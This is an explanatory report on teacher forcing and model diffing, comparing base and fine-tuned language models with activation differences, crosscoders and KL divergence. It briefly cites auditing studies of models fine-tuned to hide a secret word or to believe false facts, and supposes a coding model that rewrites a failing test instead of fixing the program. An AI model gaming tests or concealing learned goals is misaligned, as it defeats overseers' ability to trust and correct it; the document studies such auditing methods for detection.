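# Teacher forcing as a tool for comparing the internal states of language models

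## How a model reads given text and how it writes its own

Teacher forcing runs a language model over a text fixed in advance. At each step the model receives the next word of that text, regardless of which word it would have produced itself. The technique began as a method for training neural networks, and developers still use it to train language models. Researchers now also use it in model diffing, the study of what changed inside a model between two versions. They run both versions over identical text and subtract the internal states of one from those of the other to find out what the change did. Interpreting the difference is harder than computing it, because at least one of the two models would usually not have written the text.

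### Predicting the next token

A large language model takes text as input and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the phrase "So long and thanks for" as an example. Its illustrative model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, and spreads the rest over other words. To produce text, a program picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the phrase and runs the model again on the longer phrase, repeating until it picks a special token that marks the end. In this process, called free generation, the model's own output becomes part of its context.

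The program can always take the most probable token, which tends to give generic and repetitive text, or it can draw a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Often it first sharpens the distribution by lowering a setting called temperature. In the textbook's example, lowering it from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59. The network outputs the probabilities, ordinary code outside the network adjusts them and picks a token, and only that token goes back into the network.

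Each token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers that each add something to it. The transformer, the standard design for these models, has 12 to 96 layers or more. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation, or hidden state. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) write in their chapter on transformers that the vector mostly represents the current token at the lower layers and usually represents the next token by the top layers. A final step turns the top layer's vector into probabilities for the next token.

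Attention is the only component that moves information between positions. It does this by building a weighted sum of their vectors. In a model that generates text from left to right, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so position 5 can draw on positions 1 to 5 but not 6. A mask enforces this by setting the score of every later position to minus infinity, which gives that position a weight of exactly zero. Without the mask, training would be pointless because the model could look up the word it is supposed to predict.

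The mask is also why a model reads text much faster than it writes it. When the whole text already exists, a layer's output at one position doesn't depend on the same layer's outputs at other positions, so a graphics chip can process thousands of positions together as one large matrix multiplication. During generation, token 6 does not exist until the model has finished with token 5, so the model works one token at a time, usually with a cache that stores what attention needs from earlier positions.

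### The same tokens give the same activations

A transformer with fixed weights has the same internal states for a given sequence of tokens whether it reads the sequence or writes it, because the causal mask prevents the computation at each position from using later tokens.

Let h_M(x, t) be the activation of model M at position t of text x, at some chosen layer. Before the first layer, the vector at position t depends on the token there and on the number t. At every later layer, it depends on the vectors at positions 1 to t of the layer below. So h_M(x, t) depends only on the weights and the first t tokens, regardless of whether the model generated those tokens or was given them. If a researcher saves a model's activations while it generates an answer, then feeds the finished answer back in a single pass, the two sets of activations match at every position.

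So the choice between teacher forcing and free generation matters only because it determines which text the model reads, though that can still matter a great deal. The activation at position t−1 carries a prediction of the next token, and later positions can attend to it, so the network could compare its prediction with the token that followed. A surprising token may well leave a trace, but it would leave the same trace if the program had sampled it despite its low probability.

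The internal states from reading an answer can match those from writing it only if the tokens are the same. An answer saved as text and tokenized again can split into different tokens than the ones the model generated, even though the letters are identical. Any hidden instructions or formatting markers that came before the answer must also be included.

Rounding can also make two programs that implement the same model give slightly different results, because computers add numbers with limited precision and the order of addition affects the last digits. Engineers have measured this difference because reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding its good outputs) commonly uses one program to generate answers and another to re-read them. Ke, Cai and Wang (2026), in *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, compared two such programs at identical weights. For three models, the log-probability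 of the generated tokens was on average about 0.0004 to 0.0007 higher under the generating program than under the re-reading one. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026) reports a figure of 0.0008 for a standard setup.

Gaps in opposite directions cancel in an average like this, and single tokens can differ by much more. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports extreme tokens whose log-probabilities differed by about 1.0, a factor of nearly three in probability. In one example, the generating program continued "The problem states" with "that", while the re-reading program ranked a colon and a line break first. Over hundreds of steps, errors of this size can ruin a training run. But they come from the software, not from the difference between writing and reading. In the same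 paper, the probabilities agreed to the last bit once both programs used the same low-level code and a fixed order of addition. Ke and colleagues also measured a gap of zero with a shared implementation. Both papers compared output probabilities, not activations, but the probabilities are computed from the activations and the same rounding affects both.

*The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compares generation with and without the cache, which are mathematically equivalent. In 16-bit arithmetic, every one of 31,500 pairs of runs produced different text, with an average divergence above 10 between the two sets of probabilities. Rounding alone can hardly account for so large a divergence. Each run continued from its own tokens, so once a single token differed, the two runs were processing different texts. The average therefore probably reflects the differences between the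 texts more than the effect of the cache. A separate, shorter test found a divergence of about 0.11 and a change in roughly 1% of tokens, and in 32-bit arithmetic no token changed.

Researchers who want to compare activations should therefore let each model generate first, save the tokens, and then record every activation by teacher forcing, with the same software and precision throughout. Recording a model's own answer this way loses no information.

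### From training method to measuring device

The term "teacher forcing" comes from Williams and Zipser (1989), in *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*. Recurrent networks, which came before transformers, carry a single state from step to step, and those discussed here also take their own output as input. In a passage quoted in Machine Learning Mastery's *What is Teacher Forcing for Recurrent Neural Networks?*, Williams and Zipser describe replacing the network's actual output with a "teacher signal", the correct value, in all later computation. This prevents an early mistake from spoiling every later step.

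Language models are trained the same way. At each position in a training text, the model assigns a probability to the token that comes next, and training adjusts the weights to raise that probability. Jurafsky and Martin explain that the model's own guess is then discarded, and the next prediction starts from the correct history. When the trained model generates text, it predicts from its own earlier tokens instead of a correct history. Researchers call both this mismatch and the errors they attribute to it exposure bias.

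In *Professor Forcing*, Lamb, Goyal and colleagues (2016) ran a recurrent voice-synthesis network in both modes and plotted its hidden states to see how the mismatch affected them. By step 500, the teacher-forced and free-running states occupied clearly separate regions. The weights were the same in both modes, so the separation must have come from the input sequences, which were recorded speech under teacher forcing and the network's own output in free running.

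Teacher forcing can be used for measurement without any training. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in research on model editing, which changes a few of a model's weights directly to replace one fact with another. To check that the edit left other facts intact, the evaluator joins a question to its reference answer, runs the edited model over the whole string once, and counts how many of the answer tokens were the model's top choice at their positions.

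Liu and colleagues also show how such a score can mislead. Once the model has received "Massachusetts", the words "Institute of Technology" are likely to follow whatever the question was. They tested an unedited Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on 2,000 factual questions. On the two thirds where the model's own answer disagreed with the reference, it still ranked 37.6% of the reference tokens first, only slightly less than the 40.6% where it agreed. Much of the score therefore came from the given tokens. They instead compare the model's predictions before and after the edit at the last token of the question, before the model receives any answer text.

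### Two models and two texts

According to Jurafsky and Martin, developers train a chat model in three stages: first on enormous amounts of text, then on instructions with suitable responses, and finally on pairs of responses, one of which people preferred. The textbook's example of the last stage, which the rest of this discussion will use, is a user who asks how to embezzle money. The preferred response begins by pointing out that embezzling is a felony and declines to help, while the rejected one begins with advice to create fake expense reports.

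The base model, B, is a chat model that would give the advice, and the edited model, E, is B after further training has made it refuse harmful requests. In this report, "base model" means the original in any pair, though elsewhere it often means a model fresh from the first stage of training. An edited model is any descendant of the base model, whether the change came from fine-tuning, preference training, reinforcement learning or direct weight editing. When both models are given the embezzlement question, x_B is the question followed by B's advice, and x_E is the question followed by E's refusal.

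Text is on-policy for the model that sampled it and off-policy for any other model that reads it. The advice is on-policy for B and off-policy for E, and the reverse is true of the refusal. An article from the web is off-policy for both. Text can be more or less foreign to the model reading it. E could sample the advice word for word, for example, but only with a tiny probability. *WavAlign* (2026), a paper on spoken dialogue models, measures something close to this. It takes a response that the fine-tuned model generated and computes how much more probable each token is under that model than under the base model. Both models read the same text, but only the fine-tuned model generated it.

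Researchers in this area also often use probes and prefills. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a property from the model's activations, such as whether a request is harmful. A prefill is text that someone else puts at the start of the model's turn and the model then continues. If a user starts E's reply with "Start by creating fake expense reports", E reads those words as given text and then generates freely from there.

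With two models and two texts there are four activations to record.

| | Text x_B (B's advice) | Text x_E (E's refusal) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model B | h_B(x_B, t), on-policy | h_B(x_E, t), off-policy |
| Edited model E | h_E(x_B, t), off-policy | h_E(x_E, t), on-policy |

While t is inside the question, the two columns are identical, because both texts begin with the same tokens and attention does not use later ones. The choice of text therefore makes no difference there, which is one attraction of the measurement that Liu and colleagues propose. The choice begins to matter at the first token where the answers differ.

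An activation difference usually means the edited model's activation minus the base model's at the same layer and position of the same text, which is a subtraction within one column. Each of the two texts gives its own difference, and the two may disagree. Subtracting along the diagonal, h_E(x_E, t) − h_B(x_B, t), compares the models as users would encounter them, but both the model and the text change. Position t may hold "felony" in one answer and "expense" in the other, so a researcher has to average over positions or find some other way to line the answers up. A crossed comparison fills in all four cells to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the text.

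The lower-left cell shows the difficulty best. Suppose E's activations on the advice differ strongly from B's. The refusal training may have changed how E represents embezzlement, and the same change would then also affect E when it refuses on its own. Or the activations may differ because E is partway through an answer that it would almost never have started. The difference would then be an off-policy artifact, a feature of the activations that would be absent in free generation. A single subtraction cannot distinguish these explanations. Researchers therefore have to decide which of the four cells to subtract from which, and determine how much of the resulting difference comes from the edit and how much from the text.

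## The case for giving both models the same text

Suppose a researcher lets both models answer the embezzlement question, averages each model's activations over its own answer, and subtracts one average from the other. The averages would differ even if a single model had read both answers, because one answer is about a felony and the other is about expense reports. When both models read the same text, any difference must come from their weights, apart from small rounding errors.

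Changing the text can affect a model's activations more than fine-tuning does. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) measured both effects with sparse autoencoders, which approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They built dictionaries from six base models reading web text, then measured how much of the variation in new activations the dictionaries failed to capture. That share rose by about 5% when the same base models read chats instead, and by only another 2 to 3% when chat-tuned versions read those chats. Someone who compared a base model on web text with a chat model on chats would have attributed the whole 7 to 8% to chat-tuning. Building the dictionaries from web text probably inflated the effect of changing the text, so the proportions may not carry over to other measures.

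Identical text also makes small changes easier to detect. Activations vary a great deal from token to token, but on a shared text most of that variation is common to both models and cancels when one model's activations are subtracted from the other's. If one coordinate of the activation has variance σ² in each model and correlation ρ between the models, the difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). With unrelated texts, ρ is about zero and the variance is about 2σ². If sharing the text raises ρ to 0.95, the variance falls to a twentieth of that, so the researcher needs roughly a twentieth as many tokens to estimate the average change equally well. The researcher can also see at which tokens the models differ.

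The worry about off-policy text doesn't apply to much of what a chat model reads in use, because other people write its instructions, the user's questions and any attached documents. Teacher forcing is the normal condition for these tokens, and there is no free generation to compare it with. The models do write their own answers, but anyone can see from those that E refuses and B does not. Researchers record activations to learn what the output doesn't show, and a difference in the output makes that harder.

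### Two prompts in one model

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, makes this argument clearly, though for two prompts in one model rather than for two models. Xiang asked how much of a prompt remains in a model's hidden states many tokens later. If the model continues freely from each prompt, it writes two different texts, and a difference between the hidden states could be "a memory of the prompt or merely a response to different text". Xiang therefore put the same human-written passage after both prompts and compared the hidden states over that passage.

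The pairs of prompts ranged from sentences that differed in one word to sentences with nothing in common. In the main experiment, Xiang used eight passages for each pair and kept only the part of the difference that recurred across them. Beyond the first layers of trained models, this part shrank roughly as t^(−α), where t is the number of tokens since the prompt and α was between about 0.55 and 0.7. At α = 0.6, it falls to about a quarter of its size when t grows tenfold. Two unrelated sentences produced a larger difference than a one-word change, but it shrank at almost the same rate (α = 0.70 against 0.69 in the last layer of the smallest model).

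The trace fades because both runs start from identical vectors at every token of the shared passage. The prompt can affect those tokens only through attention, and its share of attention falls as the text grows. If attention were spread evenly, a 30-token prompt would receive half of it after 30 tokens of the passage and about 3% after 1,000. Tokens in the passage also pick up traces of the prompt from earlier ones, which slows the fading. Xiang proves that, under certain conditions, the difference at the last of L layers eventually shrinks at least about as fast as (log t)^(L−1)/t. For trained networks, this guarantee is informative only for texts far longer than those in the experiments.

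The trace of a fine-tune need not fade in this way. Let F_B(h) and F_E(h) be what one layer adds to a token's vector in each model, given the activations h below it. The layer then adds this to the difference between the models:

[F_E(h_E) − F_B(h_E)] + [F_B(h_E) − F_B(h_B)]

The term F_E(h_E) − F_B(h_E) is the effect of the changed weights on the same input. The rest comes from differences that already exist in the layer below, at this token or an earlier one. In Xiang's experiment both runs use the same weights, so the first term is zero everywhere and only the differences from the layer below remain. When the models differ, the first term can be nonzero at every token. It need not shrink as the text gets longer, because the model applies its changed weights to every token. Its size depends on the text, since weights that matter for questions about crime may have little effect on a recipe.

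Xiang also found that a prompt's language remained detectable in text the model generated freely, even though its trace in the hidden states faded over the course of a shared passage. Some effects of a prompt therefore persist mainly through the words it leads the model to write. The same may be true of an edit, and comparing the models on identical text excludes those effects by design.

### The Activation Difference Lens

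The Activation Difference Lens uses shared text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran a base model and an edited model over the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts. At each position j from one to five, they averaged the activation difference at the middle layer:

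δ_j = average over texts x of [h_E(x, j) − h_B(x, j)]

Averaging cancels most of what depends on the particular text and leaves the shift that fine-tuning causes on any text.

To interpret this shift, the researchers first turn it into words. One method, the logit lens, applies the model's final step directly to the shift, as if it came from the top layer. Patchscope usually works better. It inserts the shift into a prompt made of repeated words (a word, an arrow, the same word again), so that the model tends to output a word matching the shift. The researchers also steer the edited model by adding a multiple of the shift to its activations at every token while it answers ordinary requests, using the largest multiple that leaves the answers coherent.

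One model had acquired a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers, and the words decoded from it included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Another model had trained on risky financial advice, and its decoded words included "stocks" and "investments". When the researchers steered this second model with the difference and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it started writing about tripling the risk for higher returns.

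The researchers tested 33 fine-tuned models built on seven original models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty were trained on synthetic documents that present false facts as true, and six on bad advice in one area, which makes models misbehave in other areas too. Six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and the last was the cat-loving model. At the best of the five positions for each model, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope words were relevant to the fine-tuning.

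To test whether the results were useful, the researchers gave them to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what the fine-tuning was about. The agent could also send test prompts to both models. A "black-box" agent received the models' ordinary answers but nothing from the lens. Another language model graded the guesses from 1 to 5, where 2 meant roughly the right subject and higher grades required details.

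| What the agent had | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Lens results and 5 test prompts | 91% of models | 30% |
| Lens results only | 82% | 24% |
| Black-box, 50 test prompts | 39% | 1% |

The black-box agents did well only on the guessing game, which the models openly revealed. For the other models, five tokens of unrelated text were more informative than 50 chosen questions.

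Web text is off-policy for both models, so it doesn't favour either of them as text written by one of them might. The researchers suspected that overfitting explains why a model trained on false facts about cakes still represents cakes when it reads the start of an unrelated web page. If every training document is about cakes, the model can lower its training loss by assuming that every text is about cakes. To test this, they ran both models over the same text and replaced the edited model's activation along δ with the base model's, leaving all other directions alone. Predictions on the fine-tuning documents got worse in all three models they tried. Predictions on ordinary web text got better in two of the three, as expected if the shift hurts predictions there. The third model was sensitive to replacement along almost any direction, so its result is hard to interpret.

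Positions after the first five tokens, measured up to position 128, generally carried less information about the fine-tuning, but they still carried some. This is consistent with weights that act at every token. Perhaps the assumption about the subject matters most when the preceding text is too short to establish it.

### When the trace disappears

Real training data are rarely so uniform, so the researchers mixed web text into 40,000 documents containing false facts. Adding one web text for every ten documents considerably reduced the readable trace, and with equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. The mixture also weakened the models' belief in the false facts, most clearly in Llama 3.2 1B, so the weaker trace partly reflects weaker learning. Ordinary chat-tuning, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace that the lens could detect. *Narrow Finetuning* therefore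 warns that narrowly trained test models are unrealistically easy to diagnose.

However, a trace that disappears from the lens may still be present on the same text. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores that the two models give each possible next token, again on unrelated web text. It listed the tokens whose scores had risen most at every position, then counted how often each token made the list. This turned up more relevant words than the lens at every mixture, from no web text to twice as much web text as fine-tuning data, and agents with access to these words made better guesses. The method can detect a slight but consistent rise for a token that is still far too unlikely to appear in the output, while the lens needs a strong shift, so part of the apparent fading was due to the limits of the lens.

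Kocher and colleagues also found that the choice of shared text matters. For models whose behaviour depended on the language of a request, they found behaviours with a multilingual collection that they had missed with their usual web text. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured the effect of the text more directly, using 20 versions of the guessing-game model for each of four originals. They computed the squared distance between the edited and original activations on the same prompt, relative to the typical spread between neutral prompts. The median was 0.09 to 0.18 on neutral prompts and 0.26 to 0.72 on prompts about the game, about three to five times as much. Neutral text is therefore good for identifying what an unknown fine-tune was about, but it can badly understate how much the fine-tune changes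 the model's response to relevant text.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues then described the differences in words using a natural language autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one describes an activation in ordinary language and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. The team found the secret word most reliably at positions before the user's prompt, in the system prompt and the formatting markers around it. These positions are close to the best case for using identical text, because a developer supplies those tokens in real use too, so neither model would have written them.

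The descriptions also had a weakness. On three models trained on bad advice, an agent using them received an average grade of 2.67, compared with 3.55 for an agent using the lens and 1.80 for a black-box agent. The autoencoder tended to open with remarks about style, such as a "blog-style article tone", and the agent mistook these for the main finding. This pattern came from the step that turned numbers into words, not from the shared text or the subtraction.

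Even a perfect description of how a fine-tuned model differs from its base model might not answer a researcher's question. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) used control models that shared the training prompts and found that some differences reflect what was in the training data rather than the behaviour under investigation.

### Crosscoders and their false discoveries

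The lens reduces thousands of differences to one average per position. To find many separate changes at once, researchers can use a crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024. It extends the sparse autoencoder to two models. (There are other ways to do this, such as stage-wise model diffing, which retrains a base model's dictionary on the edited model.) Both models read the same text, and an encoder combines their activations into one list of feature strengths, f_1(x), f_2(x) and so on, most of them zero. Each model then has its own decoder, which holds one direction per feature:

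h_B(x) ≈ Σ_j f_j(x) d_j^B + b^B

h_E(x) ≈ Σ_j f_j(x) d_j^E + b^E

Here b^B and b^E are constants. A feature has the same strength in both models, but its direction and length can differ between them. This design requires identical text, because a single strength f_j(x) could hardly describe two models given different text.

If a feature is useful for only one model, its direction in the other should shrink to nothing. Researchers measure this with the relative norm difference:

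Δ_j = ½ (1 + (‖d_j^E‖ − ‖d_j^B‖) / max(‖d_j^E‖, ‖d_j^B‖))

A value of 1 means the feature exists only in the edited model, 0 means it exists only in the base model, and 0.5 means it is equally strong in both. For a pretrained model and its chat version, features above 0.9 count as "chat-only". The original crosscoders seemed to find many of these, which suggested that chat-tuning creates new concepts.

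*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that most of the features that looked new were not. The errors came from the L1 penalty, a term in the training loss that keeps the list of active features short. The penalty for each feature is its strength multiplied by the combined length of its two directions, f_j(‖d_j^B‖ + ‖d_j^E‖), which can make a shared concept look new in two ways.

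Minder and colleagues call one such error complete shrinkage. The penalty grows with a direction's length, so training makes directions shorter than they should be. Suppose a concept's direction has a true length of 1.0 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and the penalty shortens each by up to 0.4. The chat direction keeps a length of 0.6, while the base direction drops to zero. The relative norm difference is then exactly 1 and the feature counts as chat-only, although the true value is 0.85 and the base model already had nearly a third of the concept's strength.

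The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits one shared concept into two features. A single shared feature of strength f adds f(‖d^B‖ + ‖d^E‖) to the penalty. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature that always fire together at that strength add f‖d^E‖ + f‖d^B‖, which is the same amount. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the accurate description, a single shared feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs of features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

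To catch these errors, they developed a test called Latent Scaling. For each supposedly chat-only feature, they find the multiple of it that best explains the base model's activations and divide this by the multiple that best explains the chat model's. A ratio near zero means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near one means it is equally present in both. They then apply the test separately to the part of the base activations that the crosscoder reconstructs and to the part it misses. A shrunken feature's information is in the part the crosscoder misses, while a decoupled feature's information is in the reconstruction, where another feature represents it.

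They tried this on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. A crosscoder trained with the L1 penalty produced 3,176 chat-only features, and most of them failed the test. Most of the chat-only features passed in a second crosscoder, which used a rule called BatchTopK. This rule keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and doesn't penalize length, so splitting one concept into two features uses up two of the available places.

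The two crosscoders, one using BatchTopK and the other an L1 penalty, were trained on the same models and the same text, and they captured about the same amount of the difference between the models. Minder and colleagues showed this by taking the base model's activations on chats, adding features with their chat-model directions, and running the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. With all the features added, both crosscoders closed 78% of the gap to the chat model's predictions over nine early tokens of the response, and 59% over whole responses. But their lists of chat-only features differed. With BatchTopK, the half of the top features with the highest relative norm difference closed 50% of the early gap, and the other half closed only 6%. With the L1 penalty, a high relative norm difference did not identify the more important half. A researcher who trusted the L1 ranking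 would have misjudged what chat-tuning had changed, even though both models had been given the same tokens.

### Comparing unrelated models

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, applied crosscoders to models with no common ancestor, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Even when given the same text, these two models split it into different tokens, so the researchers had to match tokens, or groups of tokens, before they could pair the activations. They trained on 100 million such pairs, half from web text and half from chats.

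Jiralerspong and Bricken used BatchTopK from the start and had the opposite problem. A crosscoder has to reconstruct both models at once, so it tends to learn shared features first and may never learn those that only one model has. In an ordinary crosscoder, the 500 features most specific to Llama still had on average 11% of their combined length in Qwen, and none had zero length there. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved some features for each model and fixed their length in the other model at zero. On synthetic data with known answers, this version recovered more of the concepts that belonged to only one model, but it usually also mislabelled more shared concepts as exclusive. They consider this a good tradeoff for safety work, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

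Because the researchers now impose the zero themselves, the relative norm is no longer evidence that a feature is exclusive, and they needed a test that didn't depend on the crosscoder. They trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's, translated each feature through it, and steered one model with the feature and the other with its translation. They counted a feature as exclusive if it changed the first model's behaviour and its translation did not have a similar effect on the second. The reserved features did better on this test than those of the ordinary crosscoder. They included one in Qwen that controls agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Steering with these features changed what the models wrote on those subjects, which is much stronger evidence than the relative norm.

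### New features or old ones in new places

Crosscoders also can't distinguish a concept that chat-tuning created from an old one that now fires in different contexts, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge. Galichin and colleagues argue that the second kind of change, which they call feature drift, explains much of what fine-tuning does. They gave base and chat models identical web text and picked out the tokens where the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

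On these tokens, the dictionary from the base model still described the chat model's activations fairly well. Its squared error was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared difference between the two models. But only 10% to 50% of the active features were the same in both models. Galichin and colleagues conclude that the chat model uses the base model's concepts in new contexts. This is reasonable evidence for drift, but it doesn't rule out that the chat model also has new concepts. A dictionary built from the base model can only describe change using the base model's features, so anything new would end up in the error, which was substantial.

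How much a model seems to have changed also depends on the measure. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned an instruction-following version of Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and ran the same held-out examples through the model before and after. The raw activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 in every layer tested, which makes it look as though fine-tuning changed very little. Chopra then passed the same activations through a sparse autoencoder built for the original model and compared the feature strengths. After training on a logic task, the feature similarity in a late layer was 0.557, compared with 0.960 for the raw activations. After training to refuse harmful requests, it was 0.707, compared with 0.980.

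Neither number is enough to show how much changed. The cosine of 0.96 may understate the change. For two vectors of equal length, it means that their difference is √(2(1 − 0.96)) ≈ 0.28 times as long as either. A model's activations also tend to share a large component, which keeps the cosine high even if the rest changes. The feature strengths may exaggerate the change. A feature counts as zero until it passes a threshold, so a small shift, even a random one, can switch it on or off. The dictionary may also fit the model less well after fine-tuning. Finding out how much of the drop to 0.557 is specific to fine-tuning would require comparing it with the drop from random shifts of the same size.

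Galichin and colleagues also looked for drift in refusals, using the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They selected the 64 features that responded most to harmful requests in each version, and only five were on both lists. They then used the chat version's features to rebuild a direction that controls refusal. Removing this direction while the chat model responded to harmful requests reduced the share of safe answers from 100% to about 10%. Removing a direction rebuilt from the base version's features reduced the share only to about 70%. The chat version's features therefore play a role in refusing.

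But the two versions had received different text. The chat model received each request inside its chat template, the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, and the researchers recorded its activations at the last marker. The base model has no such template, so it received the plain request and a line break, and they recorded its activations at the line break. The features may differ because of the weights, the template or both. The template could well matter, since Minder and colleagues found that 40% of chat-only features in the same pair of models fire mainly on template tokens. Giving the base model the template too would have made the texts identical, but the researchers would then have recorded its activations on a format it was never trained to use.

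## The case for comparing models on text they write themselves

Running both models on identical text isolates the effect of the changed weights, but only on the text the researcher chose. People care about what an edited model does, which depends on its internal state as it produces each token. By then, its context often includes much of its own output. Suppose fine-tuning has led a coding model to rewrite a failing test instead of fixing the program. The activations worth studying occur after the model has run the test, written a few lines about the failure and begun to edit the test file. Even a sample of ten thousand web pages may contain no text that puts the model in that state.

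Reinforcement learning strengthens the case because it updates a model's weights based on answers the model wrote itself. Any effect on how the model processes other text, such as a recipe or a news article, is therefore a by-product.

Supplied text can also exaggerate the change, because averaging over texts like the advice on fake expense reports gives full weight to states that E hardly ever reaches in use.

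### The chain rule

For the models' outputs, this argument can be made exact. The usual measure of how far one probability distribution p is from another, q, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σ_v p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

Here v runs over all possible outcomes, such as every token in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. A divergence of 2 nats means that outcomes drawn from p are typically e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable under p as under q.

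The same definition works for whole texts. Let P_E(x) be the probability that E writes the text x, and let the prefix x_<t be the tokens before position t. E picks one token at a time, so P_E(x) is the product of the probabilities p_E(x_t | x_<t) at each position, and likewise for B. The logarithm of a ratio of products is a sum:

log [P_E(x) / P_B(x)] = Σ_t log [p_E(x_t | x_<t) / p_B(x_t | x_<t)]

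Now average both sides over the texts that E writes. The left side becomes D(P_E‖P_B), by definition. On the right, take a single position and hold the prefix fixed. E draws the next token from its own distribution, so averaging over that token gives the divergence between the two models' next-token distributions after that prefix. The prefixes still have to be averaged over, and they also come from E:

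D(P_E‖P_B) = Σ_t average over prefixes x_<t written by E of D(p_E(· | x_<t) ‖ p_B(· | x_<t))

This is the chain rule for KL divergence. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves it for language models. To give all texts the same length, the proof treats a finished text as if it kept repeating its end marker. The repeated markers add nothing to the sum because the two models' predictions are identical there.

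Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, use the rule to estimate the divergence between two models. Summing over every possible text is impossible, so the simplest estimate samples texts from the first model and averages the log ratio of the two models' probabilities. This estimate is correct on average but noisy, and it can be negative, although the true divergence never is. Amini and colleagues instead compute the exact divergence over the whole vocabulary at each position of the sampled texts, then add up the results. They prove that this never increases the variance, and it requires no extra computation. In practice the method is a form of teacher forcing, in which the first model writes a text and both models' predictions are then compared at each position.

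If the prefixes come from web text or from B, the sum on the right no longer equals the divergence between what the two models write. It measures how much the models' predictions differ on web pages or on B's answers. A symmetric measure also needs prefixes written by the models themselves. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, and Meng and colleagues show that its version of the chain rule takes half of the prefixes from each model.

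Activation differences don't add up in this way, but their average also depends on the texts used. A researcher who wants the average over the states that E reaches therefore has to sample the texts from E.

### An example with two tokens

Suppose every answer is two tokens long. Model E starts with the token R half the time, and model B starts with it 1% of the time. The models choose among all other first tokens in the same proportions. Their predictions for the second token differ by 2 nats after R and are identical after any other first token.

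| Source of the text | Share opening with R | Average difference at the second token |
|---|---|---|
| Edited model E | 50% | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 nat |
| Base model B | 1% | 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 nats |
| Web text without R | 0% | 0 |

The models are the same in every row, yet the measured difference is fifty times as large on E's text as on B's. At the first token, where there is no prefix, the divergence is always 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) ≈ 1.61 nats. On E's text the total is therefore 2.61 nats, which by the chain rule is the divergence from E to B. On B's text the total is 1.63, which isn't the divergence in either direction. (From B to E it would be about 0.66, if the models also differ by 2 nats after R when measured that way round.)

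If the researcher samples only 100 texts from B, there is a 37% chance that none opens with R, and the researcher would then find no difference at the second token. In principle, reweighting can correct the average. E is fifty times as likely as B to open with R, so each of B's texts that opens with R would count fifty times. But matching the precision of sampling from E would take about 99 times as many texts. Over a long answer, the weights multiply at every token, and a few texts soon dominate the average.

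The opposite error is also possible. Suppose B opens with another token, S, in half its answers, E does so in one of every 10,000, and the models differ by 5 nats after S. The average difference is then 2.5 nats on B's text and 0.0005 nats on E's. The advice on embezzlement is a case like this, because the refusal training may have greatly changed E's predictions within the advice while making E very unlikely to give it.

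### Replaying the edited model's answers

Researchers can meet the chain rule's condition with a procedure this report calls replay. The edited model writes an answer, the base model reads it, and the researcher compares the two models' predictions at every position. This keeps the main advantage of the identical-text approach, because both models read the same text, but the text now comes from the edited model.

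Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, used replay to study what turns a model fresh from pretraining into a chat assistant. The chat model answered each question by always taking its most probable token. At each position, the researchers gave the base model the question and the chat model's answer so far, and looked up where the chat model's next token stood in the base model's ranking. They sorted positions into three classes, with these results for Llama 2 7B on 1,000 questions:

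| Class | Base model's rank for the chosen token | Share of positions |
|---|---|---|
| Unshifted | 1 | 77.7% |
| Marginal | 2 or 3 | 14.5% |
| Shifted | 4 or lower | 7.8% |

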